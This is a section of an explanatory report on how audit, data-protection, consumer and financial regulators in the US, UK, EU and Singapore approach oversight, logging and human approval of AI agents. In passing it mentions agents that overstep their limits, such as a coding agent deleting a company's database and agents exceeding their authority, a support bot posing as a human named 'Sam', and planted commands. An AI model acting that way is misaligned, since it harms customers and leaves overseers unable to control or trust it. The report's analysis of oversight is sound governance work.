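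In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. According to CalCPA, a California accountants' association, amended PCAOB standards for 2026 audits require auditors to evaluate whether the information they obtain or process with technology-based tools is relevant and reliable. The announcements in PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* (2026) from late August to December 3 mention no guidance specifically on AI agents. Auditors have asked for faster help. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that a Texas accountants' society suggested a "rapid response" group.

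The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI was the first from any audit regulator, according to its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). But the guidance covers audit firms' own AI tools, so it is only indirectly useful for auditing a client's agents.

Companies that buy accounting software with built-in agents often depend on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not cover the risks of agents, and advises customers to ask whether the report has control objectives specifically for agents, whether each agent has its own user ID, and whether the vendor keeps logs of important actions. A SOC 2 report, which covers security and related matters such as availability and privacy, can support some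 of the controls a company needs, but it doesn't show that an agent pays the right invoices.

Companies may not notice these agents. The US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026) warns that "invisible AI" in everyday accounting systems can change how employees review work and what the evidence looks like. It recommends a framework from FEI, an association of finance executives. Corporate controllers and chief accounting officers wrote the framework.

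Internal auditors are also still preparing to audit agents. The Institute of Internal Auditors has added practical tools to its AI auditing framework, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026). In June, the institute's webinar *Agentic AI* (2026) encouraged members to start thinking about agents even if agents weren't in their audit plans for the year.

ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, updated its audit framework in February, including its guideline on sampling (BriefGlance, *ISACA Updates Audit Framework to Address AI, Digital Trust*). *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026), published in ISACA's journal, lists human approval, activity logs and role-based access among the controls that companies using agents commonly have. An auditor who only confirms that these controls exist would learn little about whether anyone reads the approval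 requests or whether the logs are complete.

### How much to record and how long to keep it

Apart from any legal duty to keep logs, a company has to weigh their value as evidence against privacy and cost. A complete record of the kettle refund includes the customer's address, her photograph and everything she wrote. Copying all of this into a log gives thieves another place to steal it from and lets more employees read it.

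Storing text is fairly cheap. At 2,000 conversations a day and 100 kilobytes each, a year of transcripts takes up about 73 gigabytes. If each conversation also includes a three-megabyte photograph, the total is about 2.3 terabytes. Making the records usable is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the links that show which information led to which action as the most expensive to record and search.

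COSO says the goal of documentation is "traceability, not paperwork", and recommends keeping more documentation for more important processes. A shop could keep full records of payments and account changes, but only brief ones when an agent looks up opening hours. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests limiting what each reader sees, so that auditors see policy versions and access rights, while a customer sees only the action that affected her, the reason for it and how to challenge it.

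A log can also hold a document's hash, a code computed from its contents, instead of a second copy. The auditor can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered the document since, but she can't recover the document from it if the company has deleted the original.

If the company deletes transcripts after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in December can't read the transcript behind a refund from March. Keeping every transcript until then would solve this but reduce customers' privacy. Instead, the auditor could draw part of her sample each month and save the full records of those cases. The company could then delete the other transcripts on schedule, except those in open disputes. For the deleted cases, it would keep only the amounts, version numbers and approvals for the rest of the year.

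## What do laws and regulators require of companies that deploy agents?

A company is generally responsible for what its agent does, much as it is for what an employee does, but few binding rules deal specifically with agents. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they cover only uses it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties start in December 2027, after a delay agreed in 2026. Singapore and the US standards agency NIST have issued voluntary guidance, while British and American regulators have explained how existing consumer and financial rules apply. None of them has set a limit on how many actions one person may oversee.

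### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A shop that buys a support agent is a deployer, but a shop that builds its own may have both sets of duties.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so most agents in customer support, software development, operations and analytics fall outside the category.

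| What the agent does | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Repairs a shop's checkout page | No |
| Refunds a broken kettle | No |
| Reports sales by region | No |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes (employment) |
| Scores sales staff for promotion | Yes (employment) |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes (credit assessment) |

Whether an agent is classed as high-risk depends much more on what it is used for than on how much damage it can do. An agent that can only read and rank job applications is high-risk, but the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database normally would not be.

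The same analytics agent could report regional sales and score sales staff. If a manager starts asking it which of her staff deserve promotion, she has given it a high-risk use, even though the software hasn't changed. Her company could then also take on the provider's heavier duties. A register of each agent's purpose helps only if somebody compares it with what employees ask the agent to do.

### What a deployer must do

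Suppose a retailer uses an agent to rank applicants for jobs in its stores. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The recruiter in charge would have to know enough about store work to recognize a bad ranking, and have the authority to overrule it. A separate article requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits and stop it.

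The retailer must also monitor the agent in line with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights, for example because the agent keeps ranking older applicants at the bottom, it must suspend the agent and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately. Any data the retailer feeds into the agent must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The retailer must tell applicants that it is using such a system on them, and an employer that uses one on its own staff must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

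The Act also requires the retailer to keep the logs that the agent generates automatically for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose warrants it, unless other law provides otherwise. A company that deletes all its logs after 90 days would normally break this rule, and even six months may be too short for a year-end audit. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that EU financial law already requires.

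The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, which leaves a gap when a vendor runs the agent. Singapore's IMDA advises companies to ask vendors for logs of tool calls and access history. If a vendor can't provide them, the company can look for another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

Companies may find it harder to prove that they oversee an agent than to appoint someone to do it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that many offer an organization chart as proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. IAPP also finds that mid-sized companies usually have a record-keeping policy but often can't prove that it covers the AI system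 in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week before, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives a date of August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, medical devices and machinery. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

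The amendment did not relax the requirement for competent overseers. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text, where the wording of that requirement is unchanged. The retailer has another year to comply, but it will need that time if its vendor doesn't yet supply usable logs.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

A separate duty in Article 50 also covers ordinary support agents. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule addresses cases like Cursor's support bot, which signed its emails "Sam".

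The chatbot disclosure duty appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, shows that the amendment kept the Act's general start date except for provisions with their own dates. A Tech Jacks Solutions summary of the provisional deal, written before the EU adopted it, listed chatbot disclosure among the duties that would keep the August date. A company that buys a support agent and changes its name and greeting should check that the vendor's notice still appears.

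### Decisions that no person makes

Data-protection law already limits the retailer's hiring agent. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a job or a loan can have such effects, but refusing an $80 refund probably would not.

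Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It therefore needs someone who can reopen the case and a record detailed enough to reconsider it.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a recruiter clicks to approve it. European data-protection authorities have advised that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. If the recruiter accepts every ranking without reading it, the retailer may be making solely automated decisions even though its log shows a human approval for each one.

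The UK has its own version of these rules. Its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions on March 31, 2026, according to Shadow AI Watch.

### UK consumer law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given clearer advice to companies that use agents for customer support. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A Canadian tribunal applied much the same principle to Air Canada's chatbot. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide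 turnover and may have to compensate customers.

In one of its examples, on refunds, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority expects a company to take customers' legal rights into account when it sets up an agent, as well as its own returns policy. Suppose a shop has just cut its returns period to 14 days, and a customer complains about a kettle that arrived broken 20 days ago. UK customers generally have 30 days to reject faulty goods and get their money back, so an agent that refused the refund would be following the shop's policy but denying the customer a legal right.

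The CMA also expects companies to test the agent before they release it, and to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its conversations. If the agent gets something wrong, the company should correct its instructions quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. A company could show it has done this with its test results, the dates and findings of its reviews, and a record of how long each correction took. The CMA doesn't specify how many conversations to read, so a shop with 2,000 a day could reasonably read a sample, but it would have to justify the sample's size.

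### Brokerage firms in the United States

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, covers generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) and highlights agents as an emerging trend. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, the risks FINRA sees are that agents may act without human sign-off, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or be hard to audit.

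FINRA's existing rules bind brokerages that use AI agents, and the report advises them on how to comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes FINRA as saying that generative AI can raise issues under its rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing. For example, a brokerage whose AI agent writes to clients still has to supervise those messages.

Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that a firm show it monitors its AI by keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model it used and when, and checking regularly for errors and bias. These suggestions apply to generative AI in general. If a firm's agent can also move a client's money, the firm would need to log the agent's actions too, because the text the agent produced may not match what it did.

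FINRA is still learning how firms use agents. In a later post, Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, asked firms to describe their approaches, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

### Voluntary guidance from Singapore and NIST

Of these documents, Singapore's framework covers agents in the most detail. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. A company that follows it should be able to show how it limited the agent's access, who is responsible for each part of the work, which steps need a person's approval, and how it tests and monitors the agent.

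One of its case studies shows how a company can divide that responsibility. At PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, the owner of each use case is responsible for whether the agent is suitable, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers manage changes to the model. The employees who use a draft must check and approve it, so that the developers don't become responsible for facts that only a specialist could verify.

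In the United States, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans in February 2026 to support industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's work does not by itself bind private companies. The law firm Pillsbury expects the resulting standards could influence what buyers demand and what supervisors do, so contracts may eventually require vendors to comply with them.

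For now, companies have principles to work from but no finished standard. NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* advises giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. According to Galluzzo, the project to demonstrate such a system was still being planned in November.

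### How many actions can one person oversee?

Suppose the retailer's agent ranks 1,200 applications a day and one recruiter spends seven hours overseeing it. She has 21 seconds for each application. If judging one properly takes five minutes, she can judge 84 a day, and the retailer would need 15 recruiters to check all 1,200.

The AI Act doesn't settle whether one recruiter is enough to oversee the agent. A regulator could argue that the "necessary support" she must receive includes time and colleagues. But Article 26 also lets the deployer organize its own resources as it chooses when it carries out the oversight measures the provider specified. No authority has had to decide this yet, because these duties haven't started. The retailer could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority to stop the agent, and there might still be nobody who notices when it needs to be stopped.

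IMDA advises companies to require human approval only at significant points, use software to watch for unusual behavior, and audit the people who approve. It suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These figures are only warning signs, because a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is reliable.

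Fewer approvals can also leave important decisions unchecked. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and shows them the reasons for each applicant's ranking. That is sensible, but if the retailer's recruiter looks only at the top 30 of 1,200 applicants, nobody has considered the other 1,170, who are the most likely to have a complaint under Article 22. She could read a random 60 of them in five hours, which would help her find a common error, but the remaining 1,110 still wouldn't get a human decision.

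Tencent, another of IMDA's examples, varies how long an approval lasts. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely, but permission to edit them expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a shell command can last indefinitely for that command or project. This means fewer prompts, but a careless approval could remain in force, so CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

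NIST's staff are more openly skeptical of frequent approvals. They compare an agent that keeps asking for permission to an attacker who floods an employee with login requests until she accepts one. They warn that approving requests by reflex undermines the accountability that approvals are meant to provide, and concede that there may be no standards for this problem. One approach they mention is a "flight plan" of actions that a person approves in advance.

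Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does something similar for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits and the maximum total transfer. The director makes one considered decision for the whole payroll, and software enforces it. The agent could still make mistakes within the limits, and the director has to set those limits in advance, which people in Yan's experiment tended to put off doing.

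Captain Compliance, a compliance company, argues in its commentary *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* that requiring a click for every tool call gives a company "a pop-up farm" instead of a control. It recommends keeping human approval for rare steps with serious consequences. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports that advice. But a reader who commented on NIST's post raised a problem that also affects advance approval. An agent may change tools or pass work to another agent after a person has authorized it, so the company can lose track of whether the work still matches what that person intended, even if every permission is valid.

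Until a regulator limits how many decisions a person may review in a day, a company can set its own limit. The retailer could time its recruiters on real applications, plant some wrong rankings, and find how many applications recruiters can review in a day before they start to miss the errors. It would also need a rule for days when more applications arrive than recruiters can handle. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when no supervisor can be reached. The retailer could treat a full queue the same way and hold rejections until a recruiter has time to review them.
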